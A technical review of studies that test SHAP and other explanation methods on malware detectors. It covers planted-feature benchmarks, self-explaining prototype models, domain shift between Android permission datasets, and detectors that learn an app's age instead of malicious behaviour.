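One study tested five methods on classifiers for similar-looking bird species, using images with planted changes such as blurring, a colour shift or a watermark. SHAP did best, but it gave the planted region only 69% of the credit on average. Spreading the credit evenly across the image would have given that region 40%, its share of the area. SHAP also found faint watermarks less reliably than obvious ones, although people most need an explanation method for features they would overlook.

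The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. A malware detector can also use the absence of a feature, for example by classifying a file as benign because the marker is 0. SHAP can attribute that classification to the marker only if some files in the background data have the marker.

A low share can also come from sampling noise. Suppose KernelSHAP gives the marker 0.4 and is wrong by 0.001 on average for each of 2,380 other columns, which should all get zero. These errors add up to 2.38, so the marker's share is 0.4/2.78, or 14%, even though it easily ranks first. An analyst should look at both the share and the rank.

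### Planted patterns in PDF and Android detectors

A study by He and colleagues used planted features to test ten explanation methods, including KernelSHAP and LIME, on the kinds of PDF and Android detectors that Warnecke and colleagues had studied. They trained each network to give a chosen verdict whenever a certain pattern was present. The pattern produced that verdict in 100% of test cases, while accuracy on ordinary files stayed at 99.6% for PDFs and 96.1% for Android apps.

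The researchers then measured whether explanations followed the network's growing response to the pattern. In one test, they explained the network at several stages while it was learning the pattern. In another, they explained the finished network as more of the pattern appeared in the input. At each stage, they recorded the probability of the chosen verdict and the share of the pattern among the top 10% of features. The score is the correlation between the two.

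A further test, which uses no planted pattern, checks whether the top features change less as training settles. Passing this test is weaker evidence that an explanation is correct. The researchers average all three correlations.

On the PDF detector, plain gradients scored 0.66 and smoothed IG scored 0.63. Ordinary IG did poorly, although it had the best removal score on the same kind of detector in Warnecke and colleagues' study. On the Android detector, all the white-box methods except DeepLIFT did better than KernelSHAP and LIME.

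A method can get a high correlation without finding the whole pattern. The PDF pattern had four features. A method that finds only one of them just when the network starts to respond can get a correlation of 1, and so can a method that finds all four at that moment. Reporting the share of the pattern each method found at the end would distinguish them.

### Lu and Thing's tests on Android and PDF files

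Lu and Thing (2021), in *How Does It Detect A Malicious App?*, tested explanations on about 1,000 altered malicious apps that their detectors had misclassified as benign. They knew which features had been added to each app and expected an explanation of the mistake to give these features positive attributions. They compared SHAP and LIME with their own method, the MPT explainer, which uses mathematics from the theory of investment portfolios. The MPT explainer changes one feature at a time, then chooses attributions that minimise the variance of the weighted changes in score.

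An explanation counted as good if the share of added features with positive attributions exceeded a threshold. LIME's results were the most stable as the threshold rose, while SHAP's fell quickly to zero. Lu and Thing explain that SHAP gave nonzero values to only a few features. If only 10 features get nonzero values in an app with 30 added ones, at most a third of the added features can have positive attributions, even when all 10 are added features.

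The test is also too easy for methods that give many features a positive value. With a threshold of 40%, the MPT explainer succeeded on 58% of the apps for one detector, a support vector machine. For apps with 30 added features, choosing each sign by coin toss would succeed about 82% of the time. Some of the added features may also have had little effect on the verdict, in which case a correct explanation would leave them out.

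On PDF detectors, Lu and Thing compared KernelSHAP with the MPT explainer in two further tests:

- **Removal.** After they removed fewer than three of the top features, about 98.9% of files still had their original class under the support vector machine. The result was similar for both explanation methods, so it hardly distinguishes them.
- **Addition.** They copied top features from malicious files into benign ones. With a few of SHAP's features, the detector classified more than 80% of the results as malicious. The MPT explainer needed many more features to reach a similar level.

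SHAP's results became erratic as the number of features grew. However, SHAP gave nonzero values to only about 8 of the 135 features (6%) for the support vector machine and 14 (10%) for a random forest. The rest were tied at zero, so their order was arbitrary and the later part of the curves is weak evidence about SHAP. KernelSHAP's feature selection may have produced many of these zeros.

Lu and Thing (2022), in *PhilaeX*, repeated the Android test with a new method. PhilaeX selects features that bring the score close to 50%, then includes those that individually push it towards the verdict, and fits a linear model to estimate their weights. It found more of the added features than SHAP, LIME or the MPT explainer at thresholds below 40% for the support vector machine and below 20% for a detector based on the language model BERT. SHAP's success rate again fell faster than PhilaeX's as the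 threshold rose. But the test is unusually well suited to PhilaeX, because it counts positive attributions and PhilaeX looks for features that support the verdict. The removal and addition tests on PDF files compared PhilaeX only with the MPT explainer.

### A detector that explains itself

SHAP explains a detector after training, whereas XSEC, by Shreekumar and colleagues, builds the explanation into the detector.

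XSEC learns ten prototypes for each class. Each prototype is a typical pattern, stored as a list of numbers, with a mask that selects some of the input columns. A neural network called the encoder turns the selected columns into a list of numbers. XSEC measures how close this list is to the prototype and uses the similarities for all the prototypes to choose a class.

For the explanation, XSEC takes the closest prototypes of the predicted class, typically three, and adds up their masks, weighted by similarity. If $s_j$ is the similarity to prototype $j$ and $m_j$ is its mask, the importance of the columns is

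$$w=\sum_{j\in I}s_j\,m_j$$

where $I$ is the set of closest prototypes. Suppose two prototypes are used, with similarities of 3 and 1. If the first mask selects a PDF file's JavaScript and link columns, and the second selects its link and title columns, the weights are 3 for JavaScript, 4 for links and 1 for the title.

These weights come directly from numbers that XSEC used for its prediction, but they are less complete than the term "self-explaining" suggests. The explanation leaves out other prototypes that also affect the verdict. The encoder is still a neural network and may make little use of a column that the mask selects. The masks are the same for every file, so two files with the same closest prototypes always get the same list of columns. Unlike SHAP values, the weights don't add up to a difference in score.

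Shreekumar and colleagues tested XSEC on five datasets of 10,000 to 20,000 samples each:

| Input | Classes | XSEC accuracy | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF files, 135 features | Malicious, benign | 98.95% | 99.85% |
| Web pages, 38 features | Phishing, legitimate | 93.85% | 96.10% |
| Network flows, 39 features | Attack, benign | 99.15% | 99.42% |
| Windows malware, 100 features | Five families | 94.79% | 95.72% |
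| Network flows from NSL-KDD | Attack types, benign | 99.92% | 99.92% |

On PDF files, XSEC was slightly less accurate than the ordinary network, but it wrongly flagged 0.70% of benign files, compared with 0.10% for the network. With 30 prototypes per class, its accuracy rose to 99.80%, but the explanations became slightly worse. The Windows task contains only malware, taken from BODMAS, and uses the 100 columns that differ most between the families.

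### How XSEC's explanations compare with SHAP's

The researchers used three tests of fidelity, meaning how well an explanation reflects the detector's prediction. They resemble the tests in *LEMNA* (2018):

- The synthetic test keeps the top features and randomises all the others. The predicted class should stay the same.
- The augmentation test copies the top features into a sample from another class, which should then change to the original class.
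- The deduction test randomises the top features and keeps the others. The class should change.

The synthetic test contains no planted features, so it has no known correct answer. XSEC did best in this test on PDF files and both network datasets, and about as well as the leading methods on phishing pages and Windows malware. In the augmentation test, it did best on the first network dataset. In the deduction test, Occlusion did best. This method hides features in turn and records the change in score. Across the tests, XSEC consistently beat SHAP, LIME and plain gradients, but it did not consistently beat IG or LEMNA.

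The table shows sparsity and stability scores for explanations of PDF files and Windows malware. Higher scores mean sparser or more stable explanations. The stability score compares the top ten features from two runs with different random seeds.

| Method | Sparsity: PDF | Sparsity: Windows | Stability: PDF | Stability: Windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSEC | 0.909 | 0.849 | 1 | 1 |
| SHAP | 0.942 | 0.912 | 0.170 | 0.229 |
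| LIME | 0.785 | 0.761 | 0.116 | 0.192 |
| LEMNA | 0.970 | – | 0.381 | – |
| IG | 0.904 | 0.892 | 1 | 1 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.952 | 0.956 | 1 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 0.841 | 0.813 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradients | 0.859 | 0.838 | 1 | 1 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.858 | 0.795 | 1 | 1 |
| Transformer | 0.884 | 0.921 | 1 | 1 |

Guided Grad-CAM is a gradient method, and ProtoPNet uses prototypes. The Transformer's explanation is its attention weights, which control how strongly it combines different inputs. LEMNA has no Windows scores because it doesn't support more than two classes.

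Two random lists of ten would share 0.07 of their features on PDF files and 0.10 on Windows malware, so SHAP was only about twice as stable as chance. It did better on the other three datasets, with scores between 0.53 and 0.77. XSEC's score is perfect because it uses no random numbers after training. The score doesn't cover retraining, which could produce different masks.

A more serious problem with the fidelity comparison is that XSEC explained its own predictions, while SHAP explained those of a separate neural network. If XSEC relies on fewer columns than that network, keeping those columns will preserve XSEC's predictions more easily, even if both explanations are equally correct. A fairer comparison would also apply SHAP to XSEC's detector. A control using randomly chosen features would show how many predictions stay the same in the synthetic test by chance.

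The same problem affects a case study on network flows. A packet's time-to-live value limits how many routers it can pass through. Most benign flows in that dataset have a minimum value of 31, whereas attack flows often have higher minimums. XSEC ranked this minimum among the top three features for one benign and one malicious flow, while SHAP ranked it 8th and 10th, and LIME 10th and 31st. But SHAP's lower ranks may be correct, because the other model didn't necessarily use a feature just because it separates the classes in the data.

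### Which results hold across the studies

Lu and Thing compared SHAP with their own method and reported better results for theirs, as did Shreekumar and colleagues. Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018), in *LEMNA*, likewise found that their method had much higher fidelity than existing ones. The rankings by Zhou and colleagues and by He and colleagues deserve more weight because neither group included an explanation method of its own in the comparison.

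KernelSHAP's settings may also have been poor. Its sparsity on PDF files was higher than IG's in the XSEC study but lower than IG's in the study by Warnecke et al., which used the same kind of data. Its stability was 0.170 in one study and 0.411 in the other. He et al. used recommended settings, but they also found that LIME's explanations of images improved as the number of altered copies grew to about 500.

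Some findings are still consistent across studies. KernelSHAP's top features varied considerably between runs on neural networks for PDF files in both studies that measured this. On long Android programs, IG did better than KernelSHAP in two quite different kinds of test, Warnecke and colleagues' removal test and He and colleagues' tests. SHAP can find some important features and still give an incomplete explanation. It scored best in Zhou and colleagues' test but didn't give the planted region full credit. Its top few features were effective in Lu and Thing's addition test, but it missed many of the added features in Android apps. The evidence doesn't support a fixed ranking of methods on PDF detectors, because IG did very well in one study and poorly in another.

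Planted features are also easier to recognise than real malicious behaviour. *AttributionLab* (2023), which tests explanations on fully synthetic data, acknowledges that such settings may look primitive compared with real datasets. A marker column has a clear meaning and no duplicates, whereas malicious behaviour usually leaves traces in many related columns. Mohseni and colleagues proved that conditional SHAP can divide credit among such columns. A method that misses a simple marker is therefore a poor choice for real malware, where even a method that finds the marker may fail.

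None of the planted-feature studies tested TreeSHAP on a boosted-tree malware detector. To do so, an analyst could give the files in EMBER random labels, add a marker column that matches those labels, and train LightGBM on the data. Interventional TreeSHAP doesn't sample coalitions, so with the whole training set as background, any credit outside the marker would show that the trees had also fitted accidental patterns in the random labels. A harder test would keep 80% of the original labels and flip the rest. The real features would then predict the new label at most 80% of the time, while the marker would still predict it perfectly. By Zhou and colleagues' calculation, which divides the credit for accuracy between the real features and the marker, the marker should get at least 70% of the credit. SHAP divides the score of a single file instead, so this figure is only a rough guide to the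 average explanation.

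## Using SHAP to check what a detector has learned

Researchers often use SHAP to argue that a detector is sound. They calculate SHAP values for many test files and rank the features by average absolute SHAP value. If the top-ranked features include ones that malware is known for, such as the permission to send text messages, they conclude that the detector has learned to recognise malicious behaviour and will work on new files.

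This argument combines three claims: that the detector uses the feature, that the feature indicates malicious behaviour, and that the detector will work on new files. SHAP values are evidence only for the first claim, and conditional SHAP can assign a nonzero value even to a feature that the detector never reads. The calculation uses the detector, a file and some background data, but not the file's correct label, so a false alarm gets as complete an explanation as a correct one.

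Suppose a developer trains a detector on malware from 2011 and benign apps from 2019. Most of the malware calls getDeviceId, which reads a number that identifies the phone. Most of the benign apps contain a Google advertising component that didn't exist in 2011. The detector starts with a malware score of 0.5, adds 0.4 if an app calls getDeviceId and subtracts 0.4 if it has the advertising component.

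A malicious app from 2011 scores 0.9. When the reference is a typical benign app from 2019, which scores 0.1, SHAP assigns 0.4 to the getDeviceId call and 0.4 to the missing component. Both values are correct, and an analyst could easily accept the call as a sign of spying. But malware from 2019 that shows advertisements and doesn't call getDeviceId scores 0.1, and a harmless app from 2011 can score 0.9.

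### Permissions in two collections of Android apps

*Diagnosing and Mitigating Domain Shift in Permission-Based Android Malware Detection* (Islam and Khan, 2026) examines whether detectors still work on apps from another source. It uses two public collections, each about half malware. PerMalDroid has 1,168 apps and 942 permissions, while NATICUSdroid has 29,332 apps and 86 permissions, 85 of which also occur in PerMalDroid. Islam and Khan trained five types of tree ensemble on each collection and tested them on both. The table gives the accuracy of the random forests.

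| Trained on | Tested on PerMalDroid | Tested on NATICUSdroid |
|---|---|---|
| PerMalDroid | 89.9% | 87.4% |
| NATICUSdroid | 73.0% | about 97% |

The other four types showed the same pattern. Detectors trained on NATICUSdroid still correctly classified 86% to 87% of PerMalDroid's benign apps, but only 52% to 60% of its malware.

Islam and Khan then calculated SHAP values for the random forests. The READ_PHONE_STATE permission ranked first in both. Requesting it usually raised the malware score in the NATICUSdroid detector, while in the PerMalDroid detector it raised the score of some apps and lowered that of others. The rankings differed more further down. Both detectors used the permission to start when the phone starts, but the PerMalDroid detector also relied on permissions to send and receive texts and draw over other apps, while the NATICUSdroid detector used permissions for location,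 the camera, the user's accounts and stored files.

An analyst could find a malicious use for almost everything on the NATICUSdroid list. The list and the detector's 97% accuracy would together have looked like good evidence that the detector worked, but it missed at least 40% of the malware in the other collection.

The random forest trained on PerMalDroid lost only 2.5 percentage points of accuracy when tested on NATICUSdroid, but the one trained on NATICUSdroid lost about 24 when tested on PerMalDroid. Islam and Khan suggest that the different lists explain the drop in accuracy. The difference between the lists can't be the whole explanation, because it is the same whichever detector is tested.

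The researchers also explained the same detector on both collections and found that the importance of its features changed. For example, SEND_SMS became more important when the NATICUSdroid detector scored PerMalDroid apps. This can happen just because more apps request the permission. If a detector adds 0.4 for SEND_SMS and 10% of the apps in the background data request it, an app with the permission has a SHAP value of 0.36 and an app without it has −0.04. The average absolute value is 0.072 if 10% of the test apps request the permission and 0.20 if half of them do, although the detector hasn't changed. Islam and Khan therefore call these changes descriptive and warn against reading them as changes in what makes an app malicious.

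A simpler analysis without SHAP reveals more about the missed malware. For each malicious PerMalDroid app, the researchers counted how many of the 86 permissions differed from the most similar benign app and the most similar malicious app in the NATICUSdroid training data. Of the 261 malicious apps that the random forest missed, 59% were closer to a benign app than to a malicious one, compared with 6% of the 341 it caught. The missed apps typically differed from the nearest malware in six permissions and the caught apps in three, while both groups differed from the nearest benign app in five. The detector missed many of these apps because their permissions were more like those of the benign apps in its training data.

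Judging the explanations of single apps by plausibility can miss a detector's mistakes. In one correct detection, the permission to draw over other apps made one of the two largest contributions to the malware score. In a false alarm, the same permission and RECEIVE_SMS pushed a benign app over the threshold. Both explanations fit what malware does, so a reader needs the apps' labels to tell the correct detection from the false alarm.

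### Whether the remedies worked

Islam and Khan tried two main remedies. CORAL (correlation alignment) transforms the training data so that the correlations between permissions match those in the new collection, without using the new collection's labels. Hybrid training adds labelled apps from the new collection to the old training data. The table gives the range of accuracy across the five types of detector.

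| Training data | Tested on PerMalDroid | Tested on NATICUSdroid |
|---|---|---|
| Other collection only | 69–73% | 83–87% |
| Other collection, with CORAL | 73–76% | 74–90% |
| Both collections | 85–88% | 97% |
| Same collection only | 91–92% | 97% |

CORAL's effect depended heavily on the detector. On NATICUSdroid, it raised the accuracy of CatBoost, one of the boosted-tree programs, from 84.5% to 90.2%, but lowered that of the random forest from 86.6% to 73.6%. Hybrid training recovered most of the lost accuracy, but it requires labelled apps from the new collection. Training on those apps alone was just as good on NATICUSdroid and three to six points better on PerMalDroid.

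Reducing the number of permissions helped a little. The researchers ranked PerMalDroid's permissions by their correlation with the label and kept only as many as they needed to match the full detector on validation data. For the random forest, this raised accuracy on NATICUSdroid from 82.6% to 87.4% but lowered it on PerMalDroid from 91.4% to 89.9%. Some permissions evidently helped the detector only on PerMalDroid. None of the remedies used SHAP values to decide what to change, so the study doesn't test whether a SHAP analysis can help repair a detector.

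### Detectors that recognise an app's age

The getDeviceId example simplifies a real problem. In *Explainable AI for Android Malware Detection*, Liu, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (2022) found six studies whose malware was older than their benign apps. Public malware collections often stop growing after their release, while anyone can download new benign apps from Google Play. One of the six studies, Fan and colleagues' comparison of five explanation methods, used benign apps from 2019 and 2020.

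Liu and colleagues measured the effect by collecting 33,000 malicious and 132,000 benign apps from 2010 to 2020 and rebuilding three published detectors. They explained the detectors with methods other than SHAP. For Drebin's linear detector, they multiplied each feature's weight by its value, which gives the same result as SHAP with an all-zero reference. For XMal, a neural network, they used its attention weights, and for the detectors from Fan and colleagues' study they used LIME.

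They trained Drebin on malware from one period and benign apps from another, then swapped the periods for the test:

| Training data | Test data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Malware 2010–2012, benign 2018–2020 | Same periods | 99.3% |
| Malware 2010–2012, benign 2018–2020 | Malware 2018–2020, benign 2010–2012 | 14.2% |
| Malware 2018–2020, benign 2010–2012 | Malware 2010–2012, benign 2018–2020 | 9.7% |

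Guessing would give 50% accuracy. With an accuracy of 14%, reversing every verdict would have been right 86% of the time, so the detector had learned to sort apps very well by age rather than by whether they were malicious.

The attributions are consistent with the detector using an app's age to classify it. Liu and colleagues used Android's developer documentation to find features that Google had added or withdrawn over the years. When the benign apps were more recent than the malware, added features appeared in the top ten for 90% of benign apps and 18% of malware. When the malware was more recent, they appeared in the top ten for 93% of malware and 10% of benign apps. A component for Google's advertisements had an importance of 0.92 for benign verdicts when the benign apps were more recent, and 0.59 for malware verdicts when the malware was more recent.

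The most instructive feature is getDeviceId, which is more common in old apps because Google discouraged its use from 2017 on. It was a leading sign of malware in the dataset with old malware, but a sign of a benign app in the dataset with old benign apps. An analyst who saw only the first result would probably have concluded that the detector had learned to spot apps that spy on their users. The attributions drew attention to the right features, but the analyst would also need the documentation and the second dataset to see that these features indicated an app's age.

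XMal and the detectors explained with LIME used only 154 features, and their explanations were less clear. Added features were again typical of benign apps, but withdrawn features appeared in the top ten for about three quarters or more of the apps in both classes. Accuracy still exceeded 98%. When the researchers kept the malware from 2010 and took benign apps from later and later years, the detectors' scores generally rose as the gap between the two widened. Some top features mattered only when the benign apps were recent, yet weren't in the documentation's lists of changes. Searching an explanation for features with a known date can therefore miss part of the problem.

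### Features that have little to do with security

Warnecke and colleagues found artefacts, meaning features unrelated to security that contributed strongly to the predictions, in all four systems in their comparison. For example, gradients attributed the benign verdict described earlier to the touchscreen, the launcher entry and the permission to use the internet, while SHAP returned only zeros. None of these features makes an app safe, since an app that steals data can have all three.

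Benign verdicts are harder to judge than malicious ones. An analyst can check a malicious verdict by looking for harmful code, such as code that sends premium texts, but no particular code makes an app harmless. A detector may reasonably use signs of ordinary software, such as a launcher entry, if malware usually lacks them. However, an attacker can add these features without changing what the malware does.

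Researchers who later rebuilt Drebin found similar weaknesses in its linear detector, whose explanations come from feature weights, not SHAP. Most of its features were redundant. On apps from 2019, Drebin had an F-measure of 0.979 with about 1.2 million features and 0.908 with only 19. Even a single feature, a call to getSystemService, gave good results, as it occurred in 98% of the benign apps but only 17% of the malware. But nearly 79% of that year's malware belonged to one family, and on apps from 2017 the same feature detected no malware.

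At least 89% of Drebin's features in these datasets were names of app components or network addresses, which a developer can choose freely. In one malicious app, the researchers renamed a single screen whose name the detector treated as important. The app worked as before, but Drebin no longer detected it. This showed that the verdict depended on the name and that the name had nothing to do with the malicious behaviour, neither of which an attribution can establish.

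The explanations also varied within malware families. In some families, such as basebridge, most apps had largely the same top five features, while in others, including fakeinst, the top five differed from app to app. The number of features that counted towards a malware verdict ranged from four to more than 100, so a list of five can cover nearly all the evidence for one app and very little for another. A family's average explanation, like the one Arp and colleagues gave for FakeInstaller, may therefore describe few of its members, although such variation isn't necessarily an error.

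### SHAP plots as evidence for a detector

In the cases so far, researchers looked for faults, but others present SHAP plots as support for their detectors. In *CAFE-GB*, Haneef K, Singh and Kumar S D (2026) propose a way to select features for malware detection. Their method divides the training data into overlapping chunks of 15,000 files, trains LightGBM on each and adds up the importance scores from all the chunks. They kept the top 100 of the 2,381 features in BODMAS and the top 100 of the 9,503 in an Android collection.

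Accuracy hardly changed. With LightGBM, it fell from 99.77% to 99.72% on BODMAS and from 97.95% to 97.91% on the Android apps. The researchers found no statistically significant difference, but with five runs their test can't give a p-value below 0.0625, the value they report for BODMAS. Accuracy on BODMAS must have been higher with the full set of features in all five runs, though by a negligible amount.

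They then made SHAP plots of the 20 most influential features in each collection and concluded that these were "behaviorally meaningful malware characteristics rather than spurious correlations". The plots can't support this conclusion because the researchers had renamed the features F1, F2 and so on, so a reader can't tell which file properties the plots show. Even with the original names, many BODMAS columns don't describe behaviour. For example, the frequency of one byte value can reflect the compiler or the packer as easily as anything the program does.

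The detector's good accuracy doesn't rule out spurious correlations either. Haneef K and colleagues split each collection at random, so any artefact in the training files is also in the test files. They acknowledge that they didn't test how changes over time affect the detector. They do show that 100 columns are enough to separate the classes in these collections.

*EMBERSim* (Corlătescu, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) uses SHAP much more cautiously. It adds tags to EMBER's files, such as the malware family or class, so that researchers can search for similar files. The original tags came from antivirus results. Since vendors use different names for related malware, *EMBERSim* then adds other tags that often occur together with the original ones.

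To check the added tags, they calculated TreeSHAP values for an XGBoost detector. They compared the feature ranking for a group of files that originally had a tag with the rankings for single files to which they had added it. The rank correlation was consistently above 0.3. They take this as a sign that the files resemble each other, but call the results "not definitive".

A correlation of 0.3 is difficult to interpret without a comparison. All the explanations come from the same detector, and features that matter a lot for one malicious file will often matter for others, so two files with unrelated tags might also reach 0.3. Corlătescu and colleagues could test this by repeating the calculation with randomly assigned tags. Even a correlation of 1 would not show whether the detector relies on malicious behaviour, because an artefact can produce the same ranking for every file.

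The study has better evidence on how well the detector works. The detector was trained on EMBER files dated up to October 2018. On test files from November and December, it ranked a malicious file above a benign one 99.66% of the time. This is direct evidence of how it performs on later files, but only over those two months.

### Memory recordings and explanations after the fact

Some detectors examine a recording of a computer's memory made while programs are running. Their features, such as the number of running services, are easier to understand than a byte histogram. *Detecting new obfuscated malware variants* (Madamidola, Ngobigha and Ez-zizi, 2024) uses CIC-MalMem-2022, a dataset of 29,298 benign recordings and 29,298 malicious ones, which cover 15 subtypes of malware.

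The researchers trained a separate five-feature random forest on each subtype and tested it on all the others. The best one, trained only on Transponder spyware, classified 99.84% of the test recordings correctly. This is a more demanding test than a random split, because 14 of the subtypes were new to the detector. But the researchers used the test results to pick the best of the 15 detectors, and the others had accuracies as low as 98%.

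In the SHAP plot, the most influential features were the number of services, the average number of handles per process, and the number of services in shared processes. A handle is a program's reference to something like an open file. Low values of these features pushed the score towards malware. Madamidola and colleagues explain that modern malware hides inside existing processes, so it doesn't need to start its own services.

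This account is reasonable, but the researchers offered it after seeing the plot. If high values had pointed to malware, they could have said that malware starts extra services. Hiding in an existing process explains why the number of services wouldn't rise, but not why it would be lower than on a clean computer. The benign and malicious recordings may instead come from computers with different software or settings. All the malware subtypes would then share the difference, and a detector trained on one of them would recognise the others.

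Madamidola and colleagues' results don't show which of these explanations is right, but recording the same computer before and after infection would. If the number of services falls each time, the feature reflects something the malware does. If it stays the same, the detector has probably learned to recognise the computer.

### Explanations as a warning signal

Nti (2026), in *EGAMA-RC*, asks which predictions an automatic system should accept and which it should pass to an analyst. The paper states explicitly that SHAP doesn't prove that a feature causes malicious behaviour. It proposes using the stability of an explanation as one sign of whether a prediction is reliable. To measure it, the system changes a file's features slightly and calculates how many of the top SHAP features stay the same:

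$$J_k=\frac{|T_k(x)\cap T_k(\tilde x)|}{|T_k(x)\cup T_k(\tilde x)|}$$

Here $T_k(x)$ is the set of the top $k$ features for the original file, and $T_k(\tilde x)$ is the set for the altered one. If two lists of five share four features, they contain six different features, so the result is 4/6, or about 0.67.

Nti's system, however, only records explanation stability for later analysis. It decides whether to accept a prediction based on how confident the detector is, how evenly the probability is spread over the classes, how far the top class leads, and how much several models differ. It also compares the detector's confidence with its confidence on a separate set of labelled files.

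The system accepted 93.1% of 152,000 predictions from three datasets, and 99.86% of the accepted predictions were correct. These figures support using confidence and similar measures, but they are not evidence that SHAP works as a warning signal.

One of Nti's own experiments suggests that stability could be a weak signal. Small changes to the memory recordings, designed to mislead a neural network, reversed 12.5% of its predictions. Yet the original and altered recordings shared on average 95% of their top five features and 98.75% of their top ten. Even if every change in the top ten occurred where the prediction was reversed, those recordings would still have shared about 90% of the list, so an analyst who compared only the lists would have noticed very little. The three measured figures could come from as few as eight recordings, so they are only a rough guide.

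The list can stay the same because a feature can keep a large attribution but change its sign, or several attributions can shrink enough for the score to cross the threshold. A stable list also doesn't show that the features are relevant. In the getDeviceId example, the list would contain the same two features for every old malicious app, but the detector would misclassify every new one.

Nti also used SHAP to select features from BODMAS and kept between 159 and 256, depending on the random seed. Haneef K and colleagues needed only 100. If sets of such different sizes all work well, a top-20 list shows one of many ways to separate these files, and other features probably matter too. Nti describes the BODMAS columns as anonymous and groups only the named memory features by the behaviour they record, which is more careful than calling both the columns and the memory features meaningful.

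### Testing the three claims

Each of the three claims needs a test that SHAP can't replace.

| Claim | Extra test | Result that counts against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The detector uses this feature | Change the feature in a real file and score it again; then remove it from the data and retrain | The scores and the accuracy stay the same |
| The feature indicates malicious behaviour | An analyst examines the code and compares benign files from the same period and source | The feature has a harmless purpose, or is equally common in comparable benign files |
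| The detector will work on new files | Test on later files, and on files from another source | The detector misses much more malware or raises many more false alarms |

Renaming the screen in the malicious app showed that the existing Drebin detector used that name, but retraining without the name would show whether Drebin needs it. Accuracy may hardly fall if another column carries the same information, so an analyst should remove related features together. This matters most for artefacts. For example, deleting the advertising component from Liu and colleagues' data would leave many other signs of an app's age, and the detectors with only 154 features were still very accurate on apps from different periods.

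**Malicious behaviour.** An analyst who only reads the list of top features may be satisfied with getDeviceId. Counting how often the feature occurs in each year is a better check. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 malicious and 1,000 benign apps:

| | Malware that calls getDeviceId | Benign apps that call getDeviceId |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 720 of 900 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| 2019 | 10 of 100 (10%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
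| Both years | 730 of 1,000 (73%) | 170 of 1,000 (17%) |

The call looks like a strong sign of malware when the two years are combined, but it gives no information within either year. A detector trained on the whole dataset would probably use the call, and SHAP would correctly show that it did.

Even if a feature distinguishes malware from benign files of the same age, the analyst still has to look at the code, because an app might read the phone's number to send it to a criminal or to remember the user's settings. Researchers could test how reliable these judgments are by showing analysts SHAP explanations of correct detections and false alarms without saying which is which. If the analysts can't tell them apart, their judgment that an explanation looks plausible is very weak evidence that the detector is right.

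To test a detector on new files, the developer should choose a date, train only on files from before it and test on files from after it. Within each set, the malware and benign files should come from the same period. This can lower the measured performance a great deal. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Pendlebury and others in which correcting bias from file dates, along with other biases in the experiment, lowered a detector's F-measure from 90% to 58%.

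Later files from the same source aren't enough to test a detector if that source has peculiarities. The NATICUSdroid detector seemed reliable until Islam and Khan tried it on another collection, and a later sample gathered in the same way might not have revealed the problem. Testing also has to continue after deployment, because both malware and ordinary software change. A detector that relies on an app's age can do well on next month's files and still fail once malware authors and developers of benign apps move to the same version of Android.
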